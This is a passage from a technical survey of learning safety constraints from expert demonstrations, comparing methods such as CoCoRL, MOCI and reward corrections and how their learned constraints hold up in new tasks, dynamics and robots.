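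A learner that knows neither the reward nor the limit can infer even less. The expert may value the second action 1.10 more than the first and face no limit, or value it by any larger margin and face a limit of 75%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this. For a strictly convex regularizer such as the entropy bonus, and under a mild condition on the constraints, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with reward $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$ for suitable multipliers. In the example, the multiplier is 0.90, which turns the rewards 0 and 2 into 0 and 1.10. The learner can therefore always explain one such expert without any soft constraint.

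A learner could separate the reward from the constraint by observing experts with different limits. If a second expert had the same rewards and a limit of 95%, it would choose the second action 88% of the time, and the learner would infer the true reward difference of 2. It could then infer that a constraint was restricting the first expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest studying several experts with different transitions and constraints, but leave this to future work.

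Their full theorem also covers experts who never use some actions, which can happen without an entropy bonus. The reward of an unused action can then be lowered by any amount without changing what the expert does. In the four-route example, if an expert never takes A, that can put an upper limit on A's reward for that expert, but no lower limit.

### What new dynamics and budgets require

An ambiguous reward may be harmless in the setting where it was learned but harmful elsewhere. Shaping depends on the transition probabilities, so a term that leaves behavior unchanged under the old dynamics may change it under new ones. Adding a multiple of a cost to the reward is harmless only while the constraint is active. If the limit in the two-action example were removed, a learner that had settled on a difference of 200 would use the second action almost always instead of 88% of the time.

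Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for experts like these, if the demonstrations don't determine the reward up to a constant, the learner could infer rewards that lead to different behavior under some combination of budgets and slightly different dynamics. In any world with more than one state, one expert's behavior can't determine the reward that precisely unless the learner restricts the rewards it considers.

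A suitable restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner can then identify the reward exactly if no nonzero sum of this kind can also be written as shaping plus multiples of the costs. This too is a rank condition that a computer can check, but it can't always be satisfied. In the two-action example, a constant and the cost function together can reproduce every possible reward, so no choice of features satisfies it.

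They tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted rectangles. The expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each rectangle. The learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure. The table shows how far each learner's occupancy measure was from the expert's, measured as the sum of absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| What the learner assumed | With the constraints | After removing them |
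|---|---|---|
| Known constraints, rewards only on border cells | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| Known constraints, rewards on any cell | Below 0.0001 | 0.021 |
| No constraints, rewards only on border cells | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| No constraints, rewards on any cell | 0.009 | 0.28 |

Only the first learner satisfied the rank condition. The second did not, but its error was small, so failing the condition doesn't always lead to bad behavior. The learner in the last row imitated the expert closely by treating the restricted cells as unrewarding, and it kept avoiding them after the restriction was removed.

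### Safety without knowing the reward

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid inferring the rewards at all. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), learns from several experts who want different things but obey the same constraints. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to the next car. It summarizes an expert's policy by its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature:

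$$f(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If two policies stay within a budget, any average of their feature expectations does too, because cost is linear in the features. CoCoRL therefore treats a policy as safe if its feature expectations are a weighted average of the experts':

$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\ f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^k w_i f(\pi_i),\ \ w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=1\Big\}.$$

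This is the *convex hull* of the experts' feature expectations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Its faces are flat, so each face amounts to one cost function with one budget. The learner can pass these costs and budgets, along with the reward of a new task, to any standard method for constrained problems.

Every policy in $\mathcal S$ satisfies the true constraints as long as the experts are safe. The experts don't have to be good at their tasks, so the guarantee still holds if an expert has overlooked a shortcut.

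The drawback is that CoCoRL is conservative. If every expert takes route B, the hull is a single point, and CoCoRL forbids A, C and D. In general, when the features record visits to individual cells, it forbids every cell that no expert visited. Maximum likelihood favors the same constraint, but in CoCoRL it is a deliberate precaution rather than a conclusion about which cells are truly forbidden.

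With soft constraints, the hull can exclude even behavior that anyone who knows the rule would see is harmless. The four drivers from the previous section may use roads 1 and 2, which pass a school, on at most half of their trips. No driver used any single road on more than 40% of trips, and each used roads 1 and 2 on exactly half of trips combined. Every policy in the hull therefore also passes the school on exactly half of trips, so a driver who avoided the school altogether would fall outside the hull.

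There is some justification for this. Without the rewards, the same data fit a limit on roads 3 and 4, which a driver who used only those roads would break. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside $\mathcal S$, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the experts optimal and that policy unsafe, so no method could guarantee safety for a larger set without further assumptions. Their proof allows any rewards, even one that gives every action the same value, so the result doesn't limit methods that use some information about what the experts want.

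The guarantee also assumes exact feature expectations, which a learner has to estimate. Suppose there are ten features, three constraints and 200 experts, with $\gamma=0.9$, so a cost between 0 and 1 per step can total at most 10. Under the bound of Lindner and colleagues, being 95% sure of exceeding no budget by more than 1 takes about 470 recordings of each expert pursuing the same aim, which is more than people usually provide.

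### Why one learned penalty is not enough

Lindner and colleagues also show that treating a constraint as part of the reward can fail. Their example has one state and two actions, and an agent may use each action at most half the time, so the only permitted policy is to choose between them with equal probability. An inverse reinforcement learning method applied to this behavior has to infer that both actions are equally rewarding. Always choosing the first action is then also optimal, but it violates the constraint.

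Even when the rewards are known, a single penalty shared between tasks can fail to explain the experts' behavior. Suppose two experts must each choose at random between two actions, which one expert values at 1 and 1 and the other at 0 and 1. No fixed penalty can explain both experts, because the first requires it to treat the actions equally and the second requires it to penalize the second action by 1 more than the first.

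Kim and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to their multi-task game, which needs known rewards, because they scale the penalty separately for each task. With a scale of zero for the first expert and one for the second, a cost on the second action explains both experts. But a third expert, with rewards of 1 and 0, would need a cost on the first action, and no non-negative scale turns a cost on one action into a cost on the other. The example contains two constraints, and one cost function can represent only one of them. Separate scaling therefore solves the problem for a single constraint, which is the case Kim and colleagues study.

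### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They ran each experiment with 100 random seeds. They learned constraints from one set of tasks and applied them to the same kind of task, to new goals, or to a grid with different dynamics. In the last case, 20% of actions were random during learning and none were afterwards.

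CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, and with more demonstrations their reward approached the best possible under the true constraints. The researchers compared it with three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, none of which learned safe policies. One averaged the rewards it inferred for the different experts, another inferred a separate reward for each expert plus a shared penalty, and the third was given the experts' true rewards and inferred only the penalty.

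The driving experiment used a simulated four-way intersection and five random seeds. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL produced safe policies with high rewards. It also stayed safe when it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight, and when it learned among cautious drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

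Some of CoCoRL's safety came from the car stopping before the intersection. When the hull was small, the optimizer sometimes failed to find any policy inside it, and the car fell back on a controller that stopped there and received no reward. Every policy the optimizer did find in the hull was safe.

### Does CoCoRL only replay the experts?

Kim and colleagues, who developed their own method at the same time, call CoCoRL elegant and acknowledge that not needing rewards is an advantage. But they object that it forces the learner to replay mixtures of past behavior, so the learner can't generalize meaningfully and may do extremely badly on any new task.

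Lindner and colleagues have a convergence theorem that seems to answer this. Suppose each expert is optimal, rewards are linear in the features, and the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. Let $N$ be the number of corners of the true safe set. Then the probability that CoCoRL earns less than the best safe policy is at most $\delta$ once the number of experts reaches

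$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)} .$$

In the school-road example, the true safe set has six corners. One uses only road 3, another uses only road 4, and the other four split trips equally between a school road and either road 3 or road 4. A linear reward always has an optimum at a corner, so CoCoRL loses nothing if an earlier driver has demonstrated the best corner for the new driver. For $\delta=5\%$, the formula gives 573 drivers, but 17 are enough if each corner is the best choice for one driver in six. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features, and for 100,000 corners the formula gives about 29 million experts.

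The theorem therefore shows that the objection describes the method correctly. CoCoRL succeeds on a new task because some expert has already behaved optimally for it. For a linear reward, the best point in the hull is always one of the experts' points, so the learner can match the best demonstration but never beat it. In the grid experiments, Lindner and colleagues included an idealized imitator that stored the experts' policies and picked the best one for each new reward. It performed exactly as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals, as long as the dynamics stayed the same.

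If new tasks resemble old ones, CoCoRL's losses disappear as more experts are added, so the prediction that it may do extremely badly on *any* new task is too strong. The prediction does hold for tasks unlike the old ones. With only the four original drivers, CoCoRL would let someone who wanted to use road 3 all the time use it on at most 40% of trips, although the rule would allow every trip.

How much CoCoRL can generalize depends on the features. If they record the time spent in every state-action pair, a policy in the hull has to reproduce a mixture of what the experts did. With only a few features, such as average speed and distance, many policies that no expert used can have the same totals. In a changed environment, CoCoRL can therefore look for new actions that keep the totals within its limits, while the imitator repeats old actions whose consequences have changed. In the experiments,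 the imitator became unsafe when the dynamics changed, and at the intersection it did much worse than CoCoRL on the new task. But using few features relies on the designer having included everything the true constraints depend on.

A second version of the theorem covers approximately optimal experts, who choose each policy with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. The proof assigns a positive probability to an expert demonstrating each corner exactly. Under a continuous distribution over policies, that probability is zero, so the proof doesn't establish the stated number of demonstrations. CoCoRL's losses should still shrink toward zero, because experts will come arbitrarily close to each corner. The stated number would be of little practical use anyway, since it exceeds $10^{43}$ with ten features, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

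Kim and colleagues' method can permit behavior that no expert showed because it uses more information, namely the rewards and a limited class of possible constraints. When both are available and correct, there is little reason to accept CoCoRL's restrictions. When the rewards are unknown, their method can't run.

### Separating preferences from prohibitions

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents a method, MOCI, that infers rewards and constraints together. Besides the maximum-entropy experts and shared hard constraints described earlier, it makes two assumptions that CoCoRL doesn't need:

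- Each expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the experiments, these are four types of terrain.
- The experts fall into a fixed number of groups with different weights, and the user specifies how many.

The method repeats three steps. It estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each group, adjusts each group's weights to fit its demonstrations, and then forbids unvisited states, using the same kind of greedy search and stopping threshold as Scobee and Sastry.

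The assumption about terrain makes it possible to separate dislikes from prohibitions, because a weight applies to every cell of a given type, whereas a prohibition can apply to one cell. If a walker happily crosses grass elsewhere in the park but never takes the shortcut over the lawn, a dislike of grass can't explain the detour, so the lawn is probably off limits. If the lawn is the only grass in the park, the assumption doesn't help to separate the two.

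The main test falls into this second category. All water was forbidden, no other terrain was, and both groups of experts also had a negative weight for water. The method adjusts this weight according to the difference between the experts' visits to water and the visits the model predicts. The experts never entered water, so the weight keeps falling as long as the model predicts any visits. Forbidding water also brings the predicted visits to zero, and the weight then stops changing. A very negative weight and a prohibition fit the demonstrations almost equally well, so how much of the avoidance the method attributes to each depends on which change it makes first.

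If the weight falls far enough, forbidding the water no longer improves the fit by the required amount, and the algorithm doesn't forbid it. This can't have happened often, because over 50 runs the method found 95.5% of the forbidden states on average. But the test couldn't have shown whether the method would wrongly forbid terrain that everyone merely disliked.

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI recovered the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each cell is either right or wrong, 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 to about six. Both older methods are designed for a single known reward, which two groups with opposite tastes don't have.

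Sorting the experts into groups doesn't seem to explain much of this advantage. In a separate experiment, MOCI used one group instead of two on mixed demonstrations. Its error rose only from 0.023 to 0.027, and the share of forbidden states it found fell from 95.5% to 93.5%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In this experiment, at least, a single compromise reward was nearly good enough for finding the constraints, although it could not describe what either group wanted.

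MOCI can permit places that no expert visited, whereas CoCoRL's hull would exclude them if its features recorded individual cells. But MOCI has no safety guarantee, and even with two groups it wrongly permitted about one in 22 forbidden states.

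## Using a learned constraint in a new task or environment

Constraints that explain the same demonstrations equally well can lead to different behavior when the task or environment changes. In the four-route example, four constraints make the expert's route B optimal, and a learner using any of them can earn −4 in the original park. Suppose a tree falls across B but leaves the other routes passable.

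| Learned constraint | Route with B blocked | If only A is really forbidden | If A and C are really forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Best choice | Breaks the rule |
| A and D | C | Best choice | Breaks the rule |
| A and C | D | Loses 4 | Best choice |
| A, C and D | None | Stuck | Stuck |

The learner that forbids everything unseen can't reach the goal. Its false prohibitions did no harm in the original park because the expert's route was always available. A new reward, such as one for posting a letter on D, can expose them in the same way. Moving a constraint to a new setting is therefore the practical test of whether it forbids too much, and it also reveals prohibitions the learner missed. Kim and colleagues' guarantee helps only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones and the dynamics stay the same.

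### From one robot to another

In an early test of this kind, Anwar and colleagues first trained their network on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for covering distance and had to stay out of the area where its horizontal coordinate was below −3. They then used the learned constraint to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a different robot, called Point, which earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden area, so Point's reward strongly favored entering it.

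They compared their method with two baselines. The first was a classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an agent that ignored the constraint. The second adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy and a classifier against each other. On the original Ant, their method and the GAIL baseline both reached expert-level performance, while the simple classifier did much worse.

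After the transfer, only the method from Anwar and colleagues matched the expert. Both baselines stopped breaking the rule, but they earned less than the agent that ignored the constraint, which itself earned little because each test run ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines had forbidden too many state-action pairs. The GAIL baseline had shown no sign of this in the test on the original Ant.

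The true rule in this experiment depended on only one coordinate. For Point, the researchers also retrained the constraint on position alone, because the rest of the Ant's state describes the Ant's body. This removed many features that the network could have wrongly treated as part of the rule.

*ILCL* (2025) applies the same two-stage test to temporal constraints, which can restrict the order of events. It learns them from demonstrations of four simulated tasks, including navigation and wiping a surface, then trains new policies in changed environments.

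### Replacing the constraint with a reward correction

Some researchers question whether the learner needs an explicit constraint at all. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the single-task version of the game between policies and constraints:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \Big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\Big].$$

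If the class of candidate cost functions includes every non-negative multiple of each candidate, then $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate, so searching for $\lambda$ separately adds nothing. The learner can set $\lambda=1$ and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a single function to add to the known reward. This function, $\Delta r=-c$, is called a *reward correction*.

The simplification loses the regret guarantee of Kim and colleagues, which requires a bounded class of cost functions, because a class that includes all multiples is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues argue that the guarantee usually doesn't cover neural networks anyway. Their result is also limited to a single task, since different tasks may need different multipliers.

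They tested the idea on the five simulated robots from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, most of which had to stay within a limit on their position. A basic version simply clipped the learned costs to a fixed range. A fuller version made three changes:

- It penalized any cost on the expert's own state-action pairs.
- It estimated future reward and future cost with separate networks.
- It periodically reset the last layer of the network that estimated future cost, so that the network could keep up as the learned costs changed.

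Each version ran for five million steps with each of five random seeds. The researchers measured reward and violations as the benchmark does, and summarized each across robots with four statistics, including the mean and median. The fuller version did significantly better than the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method on all four statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations. The basic version also had significantly fewer violations on three of the four, but its gains in reward were not always significant.

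The advantage was less consistent for individual robots. On three of the five, at least one version earned clearly more reward than the older method, with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. In another experiment, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations for a two-legged running robot broke the rule. Both methods still had violation rates near zero, and the fuller version's gain in reward was significant only at 20%.

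The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC for the new one and PPO for the older one), so the comparison changed more than the treatment of the constraint. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the older method with SAC, it performed poorly, and they don't conclude that reward corrections are always better. Their results show that a correction can work at least as well in the environment where it was learned, but they didn't test it in a new one.

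### How many samples each approach needs

Yue and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, compare the two approaches in theory. As before, they let the learner query any state-action pair. A reward correction is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for $r+\Delta r$. With $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and leaving out logarithms, the numbers of samples that guarantee an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ are at most on the order of

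$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for corrections},\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for explicit costs}.$$

Ignoring constants, the bound for corrections is $(1-\gamma)^2$ times the bound for costs, so the bound for costs is about 11 times larger when $\gamma=0.7$ and 10,000 times larger when $\gamma=0.99$. The extra samples go toward estimating the reward advantage, which determines the pairs that need a cost in the feasible cost set.

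The constant $\sigma$ can matter just as much because it grows as the smallest nonzero reward advantage shrinks. With $\gamma=0.7$ and a largest reward of 1, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.1 multiplies $\sigma^2$ by about 87. If a route C is only slightly better than B, for example, the bound for explicit costs can therefore be much worse.

Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that explicit costs always need more samples. They also measure accuracy in different units, one in reward and the other in cost. The paper's experiments do suggest that explicit costs need more samples, since corrections produced good policies sooner in the original environments.

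### A penalty that a larger reward can outweigh

The drawback of this efficiency is that a correction can become unsafe in a new environment. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with two paths, one of which crosses a forbidden cell. In the original environment, the unsafe path earns 2 and the safe one earns 1. Any penalty above 1 on the forbidden cell explains why the expert takes the safe path. Suppose the learner chooses 1.5. In the new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path earns 0.5. The unsafe path still earns 1 after the penalty, so the learner prefers it.

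| Environment and reward | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without correction | 2 | 1 |
| Original, with correction | 0.5 | 1 |
| New, without correction | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| New, with correction | 1 | 0.5 |

A learner that uses the corrected reward now takes the unsafe path, while one that uses a hard constraint still avoids the cell, whatever the rewards are.

The paper also gives an example on a grid of two by five cells, with $\gamma=0.7$ and a reward of 10 at the goal. With a penalty of 3, going straight through the forbidden cell is worth 1.9 at the cell where the paths split, and going around is worth about 2.4. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves have random outcomes, so going straight is worth 6.8 and going around about 4.0. Even without the randomness, raising the reward to just over 12 would have made going straight worth more than going around.

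A general theorem in the paper gives conditions for this to happen. The correction must make the expert's action at least as good as the forbidden one in the original environment, and moving to the new environment must raise the forbidden action's value above that of every alternative. Changes in the reward, the transitions and the expert's policy can all contribute.

Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four 7-by-7 grids. The new environments raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and the share of random actions from 5% to 10%. Policies trained with the corrections entered forbidden cells in the new environments. With explicit costs, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. They saw the same pattern with a two-legged running robot after raising its rewards by 10% and adding noise to its observations.

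These tests show that a larger reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. But multiplying the only reward by a constant doesn't change which permitted policy is best, so each new task was the same as the old one apart from the extra randomness. The tests therefore don't show how explicit costs perform when a new goal requires behavior the old expert never needed.

### What the dispute is really about

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated the problem of transfer. They expect no loss of transferability, because a learner can treat the correction it learned as a cost in a new constrained problem and find a new multiplier there. In the two-path example, a cost of 1.5 on the forbidden cell and a budget of zero would ban the cell in both environments, as an explicit constraint would. Yue and colleagues tested a different procedure, in which the old correction stays fixed.

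Transfer therefore depends on how the learner uses the function in the new environment. Neither paper tested converting a correction back into a constraint, so the argument for this remedy is theoretical.

The conversion also requires the correction to be a penalty on what the expert avoids. In the two-path example, a *bonus* of 1.5 on the safe path would explain the expert's choice just as well as a penalty on the unsafe path, but it would forbid nothing when treated as a cost. The fuller version of Hugessen and colleagues' method discourages such bonuses by pushing costs to be non-negative and close to zero on the expert's state-action pairs.

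*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) presents an earlier method for separating a reusable penalty from the rest of the reward, here without knowing the task reward. The method attributes as much of the expert's overall reward as it can to the task, then uses the remainder as a soft constraint in other tasks.

Turning a penalty into a ban can also make a learned constraint too strict. Suppose a network gives D a spurious cost of 0.1. On the letter trip, where D earns −1 and B earns −4, a learner that subtracts this cost from the reward still takes D. With a budget of zero, the error forbids D and lowers the learner's reward by 3. A hard constraint thus fully enforces every false prohibition, though a fixed penalty can fail to prevent real violations. The user needs a threshold below which costs count as zero, but the demonstrations alone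 may not be enough to set it.

### What the safety lemma leaves out

Yue and colleagues prove a safety lemma for explicit hard constraints. It requires some overlap between the state-action pairs that would tempt the two experts:

$$G=\{(s,a):A^{r}(s,a)>0\}\ \cap\ \{(s,a):A^{r'}(s,a)>0\}\neq\varnothing .$$

The first set contains the pairs that would earn more than the expert's behavior in the original environment, and the second contains those that would do so in the new one. Each advantage uses the reward, transitions and expert policy of its own environment. If the estimation error is small enough, every pair in $G$ has a positive learned cost, so the learner can't use any of them.

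The lemma does not protect the learner from hazards outside the overlap. Suppose D is closed. The original expert avoided it only because it was a long detour, so the minimal constraint assigns it no cost. When the learner has a letter to post, D becomes the most rewarding route and the learner takes it. The overlap may still contain the lawn, which would satisfy the lemma's assumption but would not make D any safer.

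The user also can't easily check the overlap in advance, because the second set depends on how an expert would behave in the new environment, which is usually what the learner is trying to work out. And the lemma doesn't limit how much stricter than necessary a learned constraint can be. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding every departure from the expert's trajectories would be a trivial way to stay safe.

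Soft constraints weaken the guarantee further, because an action that exceeds the budget in one environment may fit within it in another. In an example from the paper, entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, both after discounting. The learner infers a cost of 0.85, which is enough to explain why the expert avoids the cell. In the new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, which is still over budget, but the learned expected cost is 0.765, so the learner enters the cell and violates the true constraint.

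Explicit soft costs still have one advantage over fixed corrections, because a change in reward alone doesn't affect them. In one of the seven-by-seven grids, Yue and colleagues set a budget of 0.015 and raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 on, while the explicit cost stayed safe throughout.

### A bound for changed dynamics

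To limit excess strictness, Yue and colleagues also bound how well a learned cost $\hat c$ works under new transitions. They take the policy that is best under the true constraint and measure how far it falls short of the best possible score when the learned cost replaces the true one. A large gap means that the learned cost penalizes permitted behavior. Their proof limits this gap to

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\Big(d_1\sin\theta_{\max}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma_R}\Big)^2}{2\eta}.$$

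Here $d_1$ is the distance between the true and learned costs after allowing for potential shaping. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ measures how much the spaces of shaping terms differ between the old and new dynamics, and is zero if the dynamics are the same. $\varepsilon_1$ is the gap the learned cost would leave with the new reward and the *old* dynamics, and $\sigma_R$ and $\eta$ are constants. The published theorem replaces this expression with a simpler one that can be up to about 31% too small.

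As expected, the bound allows a larger gap when the cost is less accurate or the dynamics change more. But it takes $\varepsilon_1$ as given, so using it requires already knowing how well the cost handles the new reward. The theorem also requires the true constraint to stay the same, the expert's objective to include an entropy bonus, and every policy to spend at least a minimum share of its time in every permitted state.

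The constants make the bound too loose for practical use. For a grid of 49 cells with eight actions and $\gamma=0.7$, the paper's formulas imply a bound more than ten billion times $\varepsilon_1$, even with the most favorable settings.

### Learning the point of no return

Changed dynamics cause another problem, because the learned constraint may depend on how the expert's body or vehicle moves. Suppose a robot in the corridor must not touch a wall at 6 m and can brake at 1 m/s². At a speed of 2 m/s it needs 2 m to stop, so once it passes 4 m at that speed, it will hit the wall whatever it does. A competent expert never gets into that situation, so the demonstrations contain no examples of it.

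Qadri and colleagues distinguish the *failure set*, which contains the states where the robot has broken the rule, from the *backward reachable tube*, which contains the states from which it can't avoid breaking it. They prove that an expert who avoids only the failure set and one who avoids the whole tube have the same optimal policies. A policy avoids failure exactly when it stays out of the tube, because failure is certain from inside the tube and the tube includes the failure set. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations of safe behavior which of the two sets the expert was trying to avoid.

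They also prove that the idealized version of Kim and colleagues' method learns exactly the tube if the experts' runs cover every state outside it. If the tube surrounds a safe place, like the flower bed in the forbidden lawn, the method also forbids that place.

Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction sharply, with both controls ranging from −1.5 to 1.5, while the other version's controls ranged from −0.7 to 0.7. The researchers calculated each car's tube with a numerical solver, and it looked similar to the learned constraint in both cases. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The researchers suggest that learners have appeared to recover the hazard itself because work in this field commonly uses agile robots.

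If the hazard stays the same and the learned tube is exact, a robot with different dynamics can still avoid the hazard by staying out of the tube. But the tube may forbid too much. A robot in the corridor that can brake at 4 m/s² needs only 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. If it uses the first robot's tube, it can't travel at that speed between 4 m and 5.5 m, although that would be safe. If it has to start inside that tube, no policy satisfies the constraint.

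Under the assumptions Qadri and colleagues make, a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot is not too strict for a less agile one, although they argue that it would also be too strict there. If the less agile robot can do only what the other can also do, then any state that is hopeless for the more agile robot is hopeless for the less agile one, so avoiding those states rules out no safe behavior. The less agile robot must still plan ahead. In the corridor, a robot with weak brakes that reacts only when it reaches the strong-braked robot's tube will start braking at 5.5 m, which is far too late.

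The tube is more useful than the hazard for some purposes, such as the safety filters of Yang and Sibai, which have to act before a collision becomes unavoidable. Such a filter suits the system whose dynamics produced the demonstrations but might be needlessly strict for a more agile one.

Qadri and colleagues suggest reducing the dependence on dynamics by choosing features that don't describe the robot's motion. If the corridor constraint can depend only on position, the learner can't forbid 5 m, because the expert passed through it slowly on the way to stopping at 6 m. Anwar and colleagues similarly reduced the Ant's constraint to position. This works only if the real rule doesn't depend on speed or anything else the designer leaves out.

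Qadri and colleagues also propose collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. Research on learning rewards suggests how to choose the dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward. They then request demonstrations under the dynamics that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They guarantee that the learned reward will transfer to any dynamics, and in their experiments, choosing the dynamics this way greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

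For constraints, the benefit depends on how the robots differ. The two robots in the corridor differ only in their brakes, so the states that both constraints forbid are the tube of the robot with better brakes. At 2 m/s, that tube still begins half a meter before the wall.
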